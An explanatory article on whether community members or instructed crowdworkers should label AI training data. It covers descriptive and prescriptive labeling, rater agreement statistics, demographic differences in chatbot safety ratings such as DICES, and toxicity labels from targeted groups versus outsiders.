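# Community members or instructed crowdworkers as labelers of AI training data

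## What labels do in training, and two ways to get them

A label is a recorded human judgment about one item, such as a social media post or a chatbot's reply. Developers use labels to train or test models. Developers of language models collect them because nobody can write code that defines what makes a reply kind, useful or safe. A safety label records that a text is safe, unsafe, toxic or in breach of a rule. A comparison records which of two replies to the same prompt is better. Researchers call the people who produce labels annotators, labelers or crowdworkers, among other names, and the word "rater" covers all of them.

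Companies usually hire raters from a general pool. These raters may be a poor guide when a developer wants a model to follow the norms of one community, such as a patients' group or a religious congregation. The developer can instead ask members of the community to label the data, or give the community's written rules to hired workers. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on labeling and related practices. They criticized the habit of treating raters as interchangeable and picking them for past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with one another. They argue that a rater's values and background affect labels, especially in areas like toxicity.

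For example, a developer might be building an assistant to reply to posts on an online support forum for people with chronic pain. A forum rule forbids unsolicited medical advice, so members may describe their own experience but may not tell another member what to take or change unless that member has asked. A member writes that she is worn out and has slept badly since her doctor changed her medication. Two candidate replies both express sympathy, but the first suggests halving her evening dose, while the second asks whether she wants ideas or only company. A rater can give a safety label by marking the first reply as a breach of the rule, or a comparison by picking the second reply over the first.

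### How labels change a model

Safety labels can train a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a rater would be to call a text a breach. During training, the classifier estimates this likelihood for each labeled reply, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to bring the estimate closer to the label. After many adjustments, the classifier can score replies that no rater has read. The developer can use the score to block a reply, choose the safest of several drafts, or penalize the assistant during further training.

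Developers use comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, the developer trains a language model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. Second, the developer trains a reward model, usually a copy of that language model adapted to give each reply a single score, to score the preferred reply in each pair above the rejected one. Third, the language model writes several replies to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the wording of high-scoring replies more likely. A later method, direct preference optimization, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Developers call all such further training of an existing model fine-tuning.

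Lambert points out that the chosen reply in a comparison need not be correct, only better than the alternative. A rater on the forum project might see two replies that both give unsolicited advice. The comparison would record the milder one as the winner, but not that both broke the rule. A project with a firm rule therefore has reason to collect safety labels as well.

DeepMind's dialogue system Sparrow is an early example of a model trained on both comparisons and rule labels. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) recruited raters in the United Kingdom through a crowdsourcing platform and gave them two tasks. In one, raters picked the best of several next turns in a conversation. In the other, they tried to get Sparrow to break a particular rule, then recorded whether it had. The comparisons trained reward models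 for helpfulness, and the rule labels trained a separate model to predict violations. DeepMind then used these models to train Sparrow with reinforcement learning. When raters tried to make the trained system break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations.

One of Sparrow's 23 rules resembles the forum's. It read, "do not offer medical advice; instead suggest asking a doctor", with an exception for general questions about biology and medicine. An in-house legal expert helped word it. The forum's rule instead depends on whether the person asked for advice, and members who are tired of hearing "see your doctor" might count that suggestion as a breach. The two rules can therefore produce opposite labels for the same reply. If raters consistently let gentle suggestions pass, the classifier will too, even in conversations no rater saw.

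### Who judges, and what the raters must answer

In the first arrangement, the developer recruits forum members and asks which replies they find acceptable. These member raters belong to the community whose norms are at issue, though studies define membership differently. In the second arrangement, the developer hires instructed outside raters, who are not members of the community, gives them the forum's rules, and tells them to apply those rules instead of their own opinions.

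The two panels would probably agree about halving the dose. They might disagree about a reply saying that many people find it helpful to keep a sleep diary and show it to their doctor. A member may recognize this as the kind of remark that drives people off the forum, or may find it harmless. A hired worker has to decide from the rule's text whether a diary is medical advice and whether complaining about sleep counts as asking for help.

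*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard terms for two kinds of labeling, descriptive and prescriptive. In descriptive labeling, raters give their own judgments, and the variation among them counts as information. In prescriptive labeling, raters apply one belief set out in the guidelines. In an experiment on hate speech, the descriptive prompt was "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and the prescriptive one was "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with the criteria attached.

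Röttger and colleagues consider neither descriptive nor prescriptive labels better in general. A researcher who wants to map opinion needs descriptive labels, and a company that must enforce a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Written guidelines also let outsiders read and dispute the belief behind the data. But no guideline covers every case, so raters fall back on personal judgment in the gaps, and somebody has to decide which belief goes into the guideline. Röttger and colleagues argue that the worst choice is to leave the type of labeling unspecified, because the resulting labels neither represent a population's views nor reflect one standard applied consistently.

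The developer's two arrangements differ in who rates the forum's replies and in what question the raters must answer. Varying these separately gives four possible ways to label the replies.

| | Own view (descriptive) | Written rule (prescriptive) |
|---|---|---|
| **Member of the forum** | A member judges whether the reply would be acceptable to them: the first arrangement | A member, for instance a moderator, judges whether the reply breaks the forum's rule |
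| **Outsider** | A hired worker judges whether the reply seems acceptable | A hired worker judges whether the reply breaks the forum's rule: the second arrangement |

Most studies fill only two of these cells, and rarely the two the developer must choose between. *ModelCitizens* (2025) covers only the own-view column. It compares toxicity labels from members of the group a text targets with those from non-members, and the two sets differ. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues covers only the bottom row, since all its raters came from a general crowdsourcing marketplace and only their instructions varied.

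Other projects use the second arrangement without testing it against members' own views. For *Venire* (2024), a system to support forum moderators, paid participants applied a rule against rudeness from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. They first read condensed guidelines and worked through three practice comments that showed the moderators' decisions and reasons. For *CommunityBench* (2026), three paid raters, recruited for their English and their familiarity with internet culture, had to choose between responses "solely based on the provided Community Profile".

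Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tested written rules by having raters apply a company's rules on hate speech and stereotypes to conversations that attacked particular demographic groups. Raters whose self-reported gender and ethnicity matched the attacked group judged the rule broken in 45% of cases, against 39% for raters from outside the group. The two sets of raters therefore still differed when they applied the same written rule. Because the rules were the company's, the result leaves open how well outsiders would apply a community's own rules.

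Results from one row and one column cannot simply be added to estimate the difference between the two arrangements, because a rule might bring outsiders' labels close to members' views, or it might make outsiders agree with one another on a reading that members reject. Only a study that collects members' own views and instructed outsiders' labels on the same items measures that difference directly.

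Small changes of wording matter too, even within one pool of workers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four codes of conduct, covering office dress, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments. Some participants said only whether certain features were present in an item, for example whether a dog was large, and the researchers worked out from the answers whether the item broke the code. Others saw the code and judged directly whether the item broke it. The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 for clothing and comments, and models trained on the factual answers overpredicted violations. For the forum this means that "Does the reply contain medical advice?" is no substitute for "Does the reply break the rule?" (The researchers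 call their factual labels "descriptive". In the sense that Röttger and colleagues gave the word, it refers to raters' own views.)

A developer also cannot tell from a finished label whether the rater used the rule. Lambert lists as an open question whether instructed workers "follow the instructions or their innate values". In *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024), four raters sorted sentences into subjective and objective. The two who labeled in the usual way reported relying more on their own criteria as the work went on, and consulting the guidelines mainly for hard sentences. They may simply have learned the guidelines by then, but there was no way to tell from the labels. The other two had to record which guideline applied to each sentence. This made their reasoning visible, but it took about 150 minutes per hundred sentences instead of 60.

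### Measuring agreement between raters

Researchers judge a set of labels partly by how often raters agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way. Suppose two raters label the same 100 replies from the forum assistant. Each marks 10 as breaches, but only 5 replies are marked by both. They agree on those 5 breaches and on 85 acceptable replies, so their percentage agreement is 90%.

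That figure makes the two raters look more consistent than they are. If each had picked 10 replies at random, both would on average have called 1 reply a breach (10% of 10%) and 81 replies acceptable (90% of 90%), so chance alone yields 82% agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) sets out the two-rater form of kappa, which divides the raters' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 8/18, which is about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters disagree more than chance would produce.

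Alpha is calculated from disagreement, and the two raters disagree on 10% of the replies. If all 200 of their labels were shuffled and paired at random, the labels would differ in about 18.1% of pairs. Alpha is therefore 1 − 10/18.1, or 0.45, which is close to kappa but not identical. Researchers often prefer alpha because it works with any number of raters, with items that some raters skipped, and with graded scales.

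Rare labels lower both measures. Had each rater marked 50 of the 100 replies as breaches, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Breaches of a forum rule are likely to be rare, so even careful raters may get a modest kappa. James notes that the usual verbal grades, such as "moderate" and "substantial", have no universally accepted thresholds, and recommends reporting confidence intervals. Labels with modest agreement can still be useful for training. Sparrow's raters agreed on the best of three replies 67% of the time, with an alpha of 0.44, and Glaese and colleagues cite earlier work in which labels with low agreement still improved models.

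A low alpha means different things depending on the question the raters answered. Under prescriptive labeling, disagreement signals that raters misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. Under descriptive labeling, it may reflect a real difference of belief, which is what the developer wanted to record. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) stresses that alpha alone cannot distinguish these causes.

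Instructed workers may agree closely with one another and still label differently from the forum's members, so their agreement with members is more informative than their agreement with each other. Even two panels of members would disagree somewhat. The disagreement between two panels from one group is the same-group baseline, and only disagreement above it points to a difference between groups.

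### The decisions, in order

A project that wants a model to follow a community's norms has to settle several things, and the early choices limit the later ones.

1. Whether to collect new labels at all. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) tunes models toward the kind of content that a community has already accepted, with no comparisons from raters. That requires a record of accepted content, and a post may survive on a forum only because no moderator read it. Language models can also do the judging. Lambert reports that academic work finds their comparisons about as good as human ones for training, while leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage.
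2. Whose norms the model should follow, and who counts as a member. The pain forum has moderators, daily posters and people who read for years without writing a word.
3. Which kind of label the model needs. A firm prohibition calls for safety labels, and matters of tone suit comparisons better.
4. What to ask. A settled, well-written rule favors prescriptive labeling. Where the rule is silent or members dispute it, the developer needs their own views first, if only to write a better rule.
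5. Who answers. This depends on how far outsiders' labels depart from members' labels on the topic in question, and on how much of the gap the written rule closes.
6. How many raters to assign to each item, and at what price. The price includes rater burden, meaning the time, distress, exposure and unpaid effort that labeling asks of a person. A member who lives with chronic pain may find a day of reading about it harder than a hired worker would.
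7. How to divide the work and check it. If outsiders or language models do most of the labeling, the developer still needs a set of replies that members have labeled, kept out of training, against which to test everyone else.

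## How safety ratings differ between demographic groups

The members of a pain forum may differ from hired workers in age, sex and country as well as in belonging to the forum. Studies comparing safety labels across such demographic groups show how much labels can vary with the people who give them, and how poorly a group's average predicts an individual member's labels. The studies do not test either of the developer's two arrangements, because their raters did not take part as members of a community and had no community rules to apply.

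Most labeling projects use three to five raters per item, which is too few to compare groups on a single conversation. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected at least 60 ratings for nearly all of its 1,340 chatbot conversations, and more than 100 for some (DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). Several later studies reuse its data, including *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models predict the raters' answers.

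### Conversations, raters and questions

Aroyo and colleagues drew two samples from about 8,000 conversations, each at most five turns long, in which people tried, as instructed, to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe or undesirable answer. For DICES-990, 173 raters in the United States and India each labeled some of the 990 conversations, so that each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. For DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each labeled all 350 conversations.

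Aroyo and colleagues planned to recruit equal numbers of raters for DICES-350 from 12 groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Latine and white). They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label or finishing suspiciously fast. The remaining 104 were less balanced than planned. The youngest band, Generation Z, had 49 raters and the oldest had 27, and 13 raters described themselves as multiracial.

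Raters judged the chatbot's last reply. On the DICES-350 form, they first said whether the conversation was comprehensible, then answered 16 safety questions in five categories: harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and breaches of policy on polarizing topics and endorsements. (The DICES-990 form had 24 questions.) Raters could answer yes, no or unsure, with yes meaning unsafe. A rater's overall label was "unsafe" if they answered yes to any question, "unsure" if they had no yes answers but at least one unsure, and "safe" if they answered no to every question. Of the 36,400 overall ratings, 33% were unsafe, just over 60% safe and 6% unsure.

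Under the one-yes rule, a brand endorsement counts as much as incitement to violence. Two raters can also have unrelated reasons for calling a reply unsafe, so the overall label hides some disagreement. The form also mixes two kinds of question. Aroyo and colleagues wanted raters' own perceptions of safety, which makes the labels mainly descriptive, but a question about endorsements makes sense mainly as company policy.

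### The gap between experts and the crowd

In-house trust and safety experts, who define the guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations, also labeled the 350 conversations. One expert labeled each conversation, and a pool of five checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The expert chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%.

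The one-yes rule cannot explain why the crowd was more lenient, since it makes raters' overall labels more likely to be unsafe. The experts may hold a stricter standard, or they may notice things that untrained readers miss. In the forum project, the moderators are in a similar position to the experts, because they write the rules and know what they are for. The comparison therefore suggests that a crowd given a detailed questionnaire may still judge differently from the people who set the standard. It is weak evidence for the forum, though, because the standard was a company's and the raters worked from a list of questions instead of a community's rules.

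The 34% is also not a rate to expect elsewhere, because Aroyo and colleagues chose the conversations so that about half already had an unsafe label and half a safe one, while unsafe replies are much rarer in ordinary use. If the expert labels split exactly evenly, the crowd passed 105 of the 175 conversations the experts called unsafe (60%) and objected to 14 of the 175 they called safe (8%).

Suppose the same two rates held for 1,000 everyday conversations, of which the experts would call 20 unsafe. The experts and the crowd would then disagree on 12 of the 20 and about 78 of the other 980, or 9% overall. The crowd would now be the stricter side in most of the disagreements. These figures are only an illustration, because the safe conversations in DICES came from people trying to cause trouble and were probably harder to judge than everyday ones.

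### The size of group differences

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyzed both DICES samples together, with 252 raters and about 101,000 overall ratings. The researchers could not simply compare the groups' averages, because ratings from one person tend to lean the same way. In a group of ten, one rater who calls nearly everything unsafe can make the whole group look strict.

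A multilevel model deals with this by jointly estimating how strict each rater is, how dangerous each conversation appears, and how much the rater's race, gender, age and education add. These effects sum to a hidden score. Low scores produce the label "safe", middle scores "unsure" and high scores "unsafe". The estimated group effect is the difference that remains after accounting for differences between individual raters and between conversations. Each estimate has a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right.

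Homan and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an unsafe rating are its probability divided by the probability of any other rating. A ratio of 1 means a group's odds are the same as the comparison group's, and a ratio above 1 means the group is more likely to give an unsafe rating. Because the researchers used a probit model, these figures are not strictly odds ratios, and they are a better guide to the direction and relative size of the effects than to the literal odds. The table gives the results of their simpler model, in which the effect of each characteristic does not depend on the others.

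| Comparison | Estimated ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian raters against white raters | 3.08 | 2.17 to 4.39 |
| Indigenous against white | 2.27 | 1.24 to 4.23 |
| Latine against white | 1.28 | 0.89 to 1.86 |
| Black against white | 1.14 | 0.78 to 1.70 |
| East Asian against white | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.77 |
| Women against men | 1.25 | 0.98 to 1.59 |
| Trend from younger to older age bands | 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.74 |

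The most precise result is that younger raters answered "unsafe" more often. Two sentences in the paper's results section state the reverse, but the coefficients, plots and discussion all support this trend. South Asian raters had the largest ratio, but this may partly reflect where raters lived, because about half of the DICES-990 raters lived in India and the model had no separate term for country. The Indigenous group had only ten raters.

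Homan and colleagues also looked for intersectional effects, which are differences that appear only in a combination of characteristics, by fitting models in which the effect of race could vary with gender, age and education. For example, compared with the gap between women and men among white raters, the gap among East Asian raters shifted toward "safe" by a factor of 0.47 (0.23 to 0.93). Among South Asian raters it shifted toward "unsafe" by a factor of 1.56, but the interval (0.87 to 2.83) includes 1, which would mean no shift.

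The estimated chance that an Indigenous woman would rate a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for conversations that experts had graded benign to 53% for those graded extreme, while for white women it rose by 11 percentage points. Homan and colleagues also highlight a tripled tendency to say unsafe among Indigenous raters without a college education, but the interval for that estimate, 0.79 to 15.7, is too wide to support much.

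Homan and colleagues conclude from these models that race matters only in combination with other factors. But in their simpler model, which has no combined terms, three of the groups in the table differ clearly from white raters. In a model with combined terms, the figure for race alone describes only the reference category (here men with a degree, among other traits), so a small figure does not mean that race makes no difference on average. The combined terms also added little predictive power, as Homan and colleagues acknowledge.

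Differences between individual raters were larger than most of these group effects. In a version of the model without demographics, the hidden score varied nearly as much between raters as between conversations. Rater and conversation together accounted for about 59% of the variation in that score. Adding demographics and the batch of conversations raised this only to 60%, and the spread between individual raters stayed about the same.

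Two groups can also have similar average ratings but differ sharply on a single conversation. Black and white raters barely differ in the table, but 70% of Black raters and 36% of white raters called one conversation unsafe. In it, the user proposes to "look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap. That is plausible, but with about 25 raters in each group and 350 conversations to choose from, chance alone could produce a few gaps this wide. A researcher would want to predict such a gap beforehand or replicate it with new raters before trusting it.

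### From group averages to individual raters

Even in the lynching example, 30% of the Black raters did not call the reply unsafe, and 36% of the white raters did. A developer who hired one Black rater to supply "the Black view" would have had a 30% chance of getting the opposite label. Inferring an individual's behavior from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger et al., 2023) tested whether demographics help a model predict individual raters' labels. It used 111,780 toxicity labels that 5,002 people in the United States gave to comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The baseline model had a separate component for each rater, trained on that rater's labels. A second model added a component shared by everyone in the same group, such as all women or everyone aged 25 to 34. A third had the same extra components but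 assigned raters to groups at random, to check whether any gain came from the demographic information or from the model being bigger.

The demographic model did not significantly outperform the baseline or the random model for any group. For example, on women's labels, the baseline scored 62.2 on a 100-point accuracy measure, the demographic model 62.3 and the random model 62.4. Orlikowski and colleagues note that all three models were trained on labels from each rater, which may already have provided any information that group membership could add. The comments covered toxicity in general, and the researchers expect demographics to matter more when the content is about the groups in question. They also tested one characteristic at a time, which would miss intersectional effects.

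A project more often needs to predict how people it has not yet hired will label items. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this on five labeling tasks, including one that used DICES-350. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each rater's label from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an identification number for the rater. When the training data included other labels from the same raters, demographics improved predictions a little and the identification number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For raters absent from the training data, demographics gave a negligible gain over the text alone.

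The gains in the first of these results came mainly from raters whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data, so they don't show that the model learned about groups. If only one rater is a Latina woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her. The model learns how she labels but cannot apply this to another person with a similar profile.

These studies judged predictions one label at a time. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes demographics look less useful than they are. They treat a label as the sum of three parts: how a broad pool of people would judge the text, how far the rater's demographic profile shifts that judgment, and a remainder specific to the individual rater. Demographic information can help predict the first two parts but not the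 third. Averaging the labels of *n* raters divides the variance of the third part by *n*, which makes the small demographic shift easier to see.

If half of all raters call a reply unsafe but 60% of one age group do, knowing a rater's age barely helps predict that rater's label. In a panel of 25 people from the group, the share calling the reply unsafe would typically vary by about 10 percentage points through chance alone, as much as the difference itself. In a panel of 100, it would vary by about 5 points, and the difference would start to be detectable.

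Wang and colleagues tested the argument on DICES and two datasets about offensive language by having language models predict the ratings with and without demographic profiles. For individual labels, the profiles raised balanced accuracy from 58.7% to 58.9% at best, where guessing scores 50%. When the researchers averaged the predictions over everyone who rated an item, the profiles cut the squared error by about a third. Some of that gain had little to do with capturing the views of particular groups. Without profiles, the models too often predicted that almost nobody would object to a text, and giving them a varied set of profiles made them predict more disagreement.

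The underlying differences were small. In DICES, no single characteristic explained more than 1.7% of the variation among labels on the same item. Across the three datasets, two raters from the same demographic group agreed only slightly more often than two from different groups, by at most 3.1 percentage points, while overall agreement ranged from 63% to 71%. The differences look larger in the table from Homan and colleagues because its ratios describe average leanings over hundreds of conversations, where even a modest tendency adds up.

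A forum project could therefore use group averages to decide whether its pool is missing a kind of rater, but filling a demographic quota would not let it predict any individual recruit's ratings. To learn how a group views a particular reply, the project needs many ratings of that reply from members of that group.

### The rules behind the labels

Disagreement between raters calls for better training if they misread the task, a clearer policy if its wording is vague, or a discussion about whose view should count if their values differ. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these causes apart by inferring the implicit rules that raters follow.

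Their method starts from a list of features a conversation might contain, such as a false claim or a chatbot that changes the subject. A language model marks which features each DICES conversation has. An algorithm then searches for short rules that reproduce a rater's labels, for example "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". A conversation that triggers no rule counts as safe. As a check, the researchers told one copy of a language model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The rules inferred from the two sets of labels differed as expected.

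Oesterling and colleagues compared each DICES rater's rules with rules inferred from the expert labels. Some raters marked conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely. They had misread the task and judged the whole conversation instead of the last reply. Others objected when the chatbot dodged a harmful remark without challenging it, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts accepted such replies, but the policy was unclear on whether they were safe. In all of these cases the raters were stricter than the experts, so these disagreements do not explain the much larger number of conversations that only the experts called unsafe.

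The researchers also inferred rules from the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answers kindly and changes the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials called this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough. Raters with a college education called this unsafe, while raters with a high school education or less called it safe. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations they found unsafe but the overall majority found safe, and a dataset that keeps only the majority label loses those objections.

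An inferred rule can single out the right conversation without giving the raters' reason. The rule that matched the tea conversation combined false claims, coordinated misinformation, a user considering some action and a chatbot refusing to answer. It did not mention medical advice, which is presumably what the raters minded. Oesterling and colleagues say that the method shows what raters disagree about but not why, and that nobody should use a group's rules to predict an individual's decisions.

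The most useful finding for the forum project is that raters misread the task. Outside raters might penalize a reply because the member's post contained medical advice. A developer who saw only the labels could conclude that outsiders do not share the forum's norms, when clearer instructions would have fixed the problem.

### When a project should measure the difference itself

DICES does not show how far a forum's members would differ from outsiders, because its organizers recruited people by age, gender, ethnicity and country. Being in the same age group does not give people shared norms the way years on the same forum might, so the differences between a community and the general pool could be larger or smaller than those in DICES. DICES also did not test whether outsiders can apply a community's rules. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026)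 reviewed safety datasets that recorded raters' backgrounds and found none that balanced raters by both culture and demographics, so a project with an international community has little published data to consult.

A project should run its own comparison if it is considering outside raters for a subject that community members know from experience, and the result could change whom it hires. The comparison is less useful if members will label everything anyway. It is also premature while the project is still rewriting its instructions, because the results would reflect confusion about the instructions as well as real differences.

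A suitable method from *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides the agreement within a group by the agreement between that group and everyone else. Suppose 25 forum members and 25 outsiders label the same 100 replies. If members agree with one another at an alpha of 0.40, and with outsiders at 0.25 on a matching measure, the ratio is 1.6. A ratio near 1 would mean that members agree with outsiders about as well as with each other.

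To see whether the ratio of 1.6 could be due to chance, the researcher randomly reassigns the tags "member" and "outsider" among the 50 people, keeps their labels unchanged, and recomputes the ratio. If only 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce a ratio of 1.6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation. The researcher shuffles whole people instead of single labels because one rater's labels are not independent of each other, which is also why Homan and colleagues needed a multilevel model.

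Such a pilot has to balance the number of groups against the number of raters in each. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, collected 31,980 ratings on 1,000 pairs of prompt and image from 30 intersecting demographic groups. That is about one rater per group for each pair, which is enough to estimate how a group tends to rate overall but not how it rates a particular image. The forum project would do better with two large panels than with many small ones. It should also look at the individual replies on which the panels differ most, because a small average difference can hide a few large ones, and the rule may need rewriting to address those replies. A third panel of outsiders, working from the forum's written rule, would show how much of the gap the rule closes.

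## How labels from a targeted group differ from outsiders' labels

Most of the chatbot conversations in the previous section had no particular connection to the groups whose ratings the researchers compared. Membership may matter more when a text is about the rater's own group. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) give two reasons for seeking the judgment of the people a text targets. They suffer any harm the text does, and they probably know the most about that kind of harm. A majority vote can fail to reflect their judgment, because a small group may supply only one rater in five, or none.

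Two large datasets compare toxicity labels from members of targeted groups with labels from outsiders. In both, the members identify with a broad group, such as LGBTQ people, which is a looser tie than taking part in the same forum. Neither project gave its outside raters rules written by the community, so the results show how much outsiders' labels differ from members' without such rules, but not how much the rules would help.

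### Three pools and 25,500 comments

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of raters in the United States, all aged 18 to 35. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 comments from a defunct platform for discussing news stories. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither.

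Raters scored toxicity as −2 (very toxic), −1 (toxic), 0 (unsure) or 1 (not toxic). They also marked identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. The instructions defined a toxic comment as one likely to make people leave a discussion. Applicants had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions correctly and saw an explanation after each mistake. The screening avoided ambiguous comments about the two groups, but it may still have given all three pools a common standard and narrowed the differences between them.

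The odds ratios in the table compare the control pool with each group's own members, so a ratio below 1 means outsiders applied the label less often than members did. The last two columns give the share of comments on which the two pools' average ratings differed by at least one point.

| Label | Odds ratio, control to LGBTQ | Odds ratio, control to African American | Large differences, LGBTQ | Large differences, African American |
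|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Most of the ratios are close to 1. If LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, a ratio of 0.957 would mean the control pool called 19.3% toxic. Such a small difference is statistically significant only because the study had 382,500 sets of ratings. The ratios for threats are further from 1, but the differences may still be small in practice. If African American raters saw a threat in 2% of comments, the control pool would see one in about 1.4%.

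### Small averages and large differences

Two groups can have similar averages and still disagree sharply about particular comments, as with the DICES conversations. If members object to one comment that outsiders accept, and outsiders object to another that members accept, both groups object at the same rate but disagree on both comments. Goyal and colleagues found large differences in both directions, in roughly equal numbers, and these mostly cancel out in the odds ratios.

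In one example, a comment sarcastically suggested that a man was "not brown enough" to be called a terrorist. All five control raters called it toxic, but none of the five African American raters did. Another comment complained that a news story had not mentioned that a killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called it toxic, but no control rater did. Four of five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, while no LGBTQ rater did.

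Among comments that the two pools scored very differently for toxicity, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about 49% of comments on which the pools had identical averages. Goyal and colleagues conclude that projects should consult members about comments that mention their group. The advice is sensible, but these percentages support it only weakly. By design, about two-thirds of the whole sample mentioned one of the two groups, so 71% is only slightly above what a random draw would give. The 49% is the more unusual figure, and many of the comments behind it were probably harmless remarks that no rater found toxic. Comments about identity may simply be more contentious for everyone.

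Contentious comments also produce large differences by chance. Suppose half the people in a pool would call a comment toxic (−1) and half not toxic (1). The average ratings of two panels of five drawn from that pool would differ by at least one point about 11% of the time. If only a tenth would call the comment toxic, this would happen about 1% of the time. Some of the 12% in the table must therefore reflect which five people happened to rate a comment.

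Two panels drawn from the same pool can even give completely opposite labels by chance. If the pool is evenly split on a comment, two panels of five will be unanimous in opposite directions about once in 512 tries, and a set of 25,500 comments may contain thousands of evenly split ones. So the examples above are persuasive mainly because their content suggests why the groups might read them differently.

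### Eight groups and 6,822 posts

*ModelCitizens* covers posts about women and about Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people. Its 828 raters all lived in the United States. Three raters from the targeted group and three from outside it judged each of 6,822 posts. They gave their own opinion of how toxic the post was to the targeted group on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted scores above 3 as toxic. For an outsider, this question mixes a personal judgment with a guess about how group members would react, and the guess may be wrong.

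The posts are synthetic. A language model wrote 2,520 of them for an earlier dataset, and the other 4,302 place the same statements in invented Reddit-style discussions, some hostile and some neutral, so one contested statement can count up to three times.

Members and outsiders labeled 27.5% of posts differently. Overall, outsiders saw harm where members saw none more often than the reverse. This pattern was clearest for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, and also held for posts about Black people. The researchers suggest that Americans have become especially alert to harm against some of these groups. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of disagreement were closer to equally common. Adding a discussion around the statement reduced disagreement for posts about Asian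 and Black people and increased it for the other groups.

Other studies found a different pattern. In Goyal's data, outsiders were slightly less likely than members to apply most labels. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports a mild tendency for people to see more hate against their own group than outsiders do, though not in every group. These studies used different texts and questions, and either could have affected the direction of the difference. A project therefore cannot assume that outsiders will be too lenient or too strict when they label content about the community it covers.

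### What two panels from one group would do

The 27.5% would mean little if two panels of members disagreed just as often, which can easily happen. Suppose each person in a group has a 0.7 chance of calling a certain post toxic, and a panel of three labels the post toxic if at least two of its members do. All three do so with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and exactly two do so with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The panel therefore labels the post toxic with probability 0.784 and not toxic with probability 0.216. Two such panels disagree with probability 2 × 0.784 × 0.216, or about 34%.

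| Chance that one rater says "toxic" | Chance that a panel of three does | Chance that two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 46% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 5% |

The last column gives the same-group baseline for each kind of post. Two panels from the same group would disagree on 27.5% of posts if about 74% of the group agreed on each post. That rate is well above the baseline if nearly all the posts are clear cases, and below it if most are as divisive as those in the 0.7 row.

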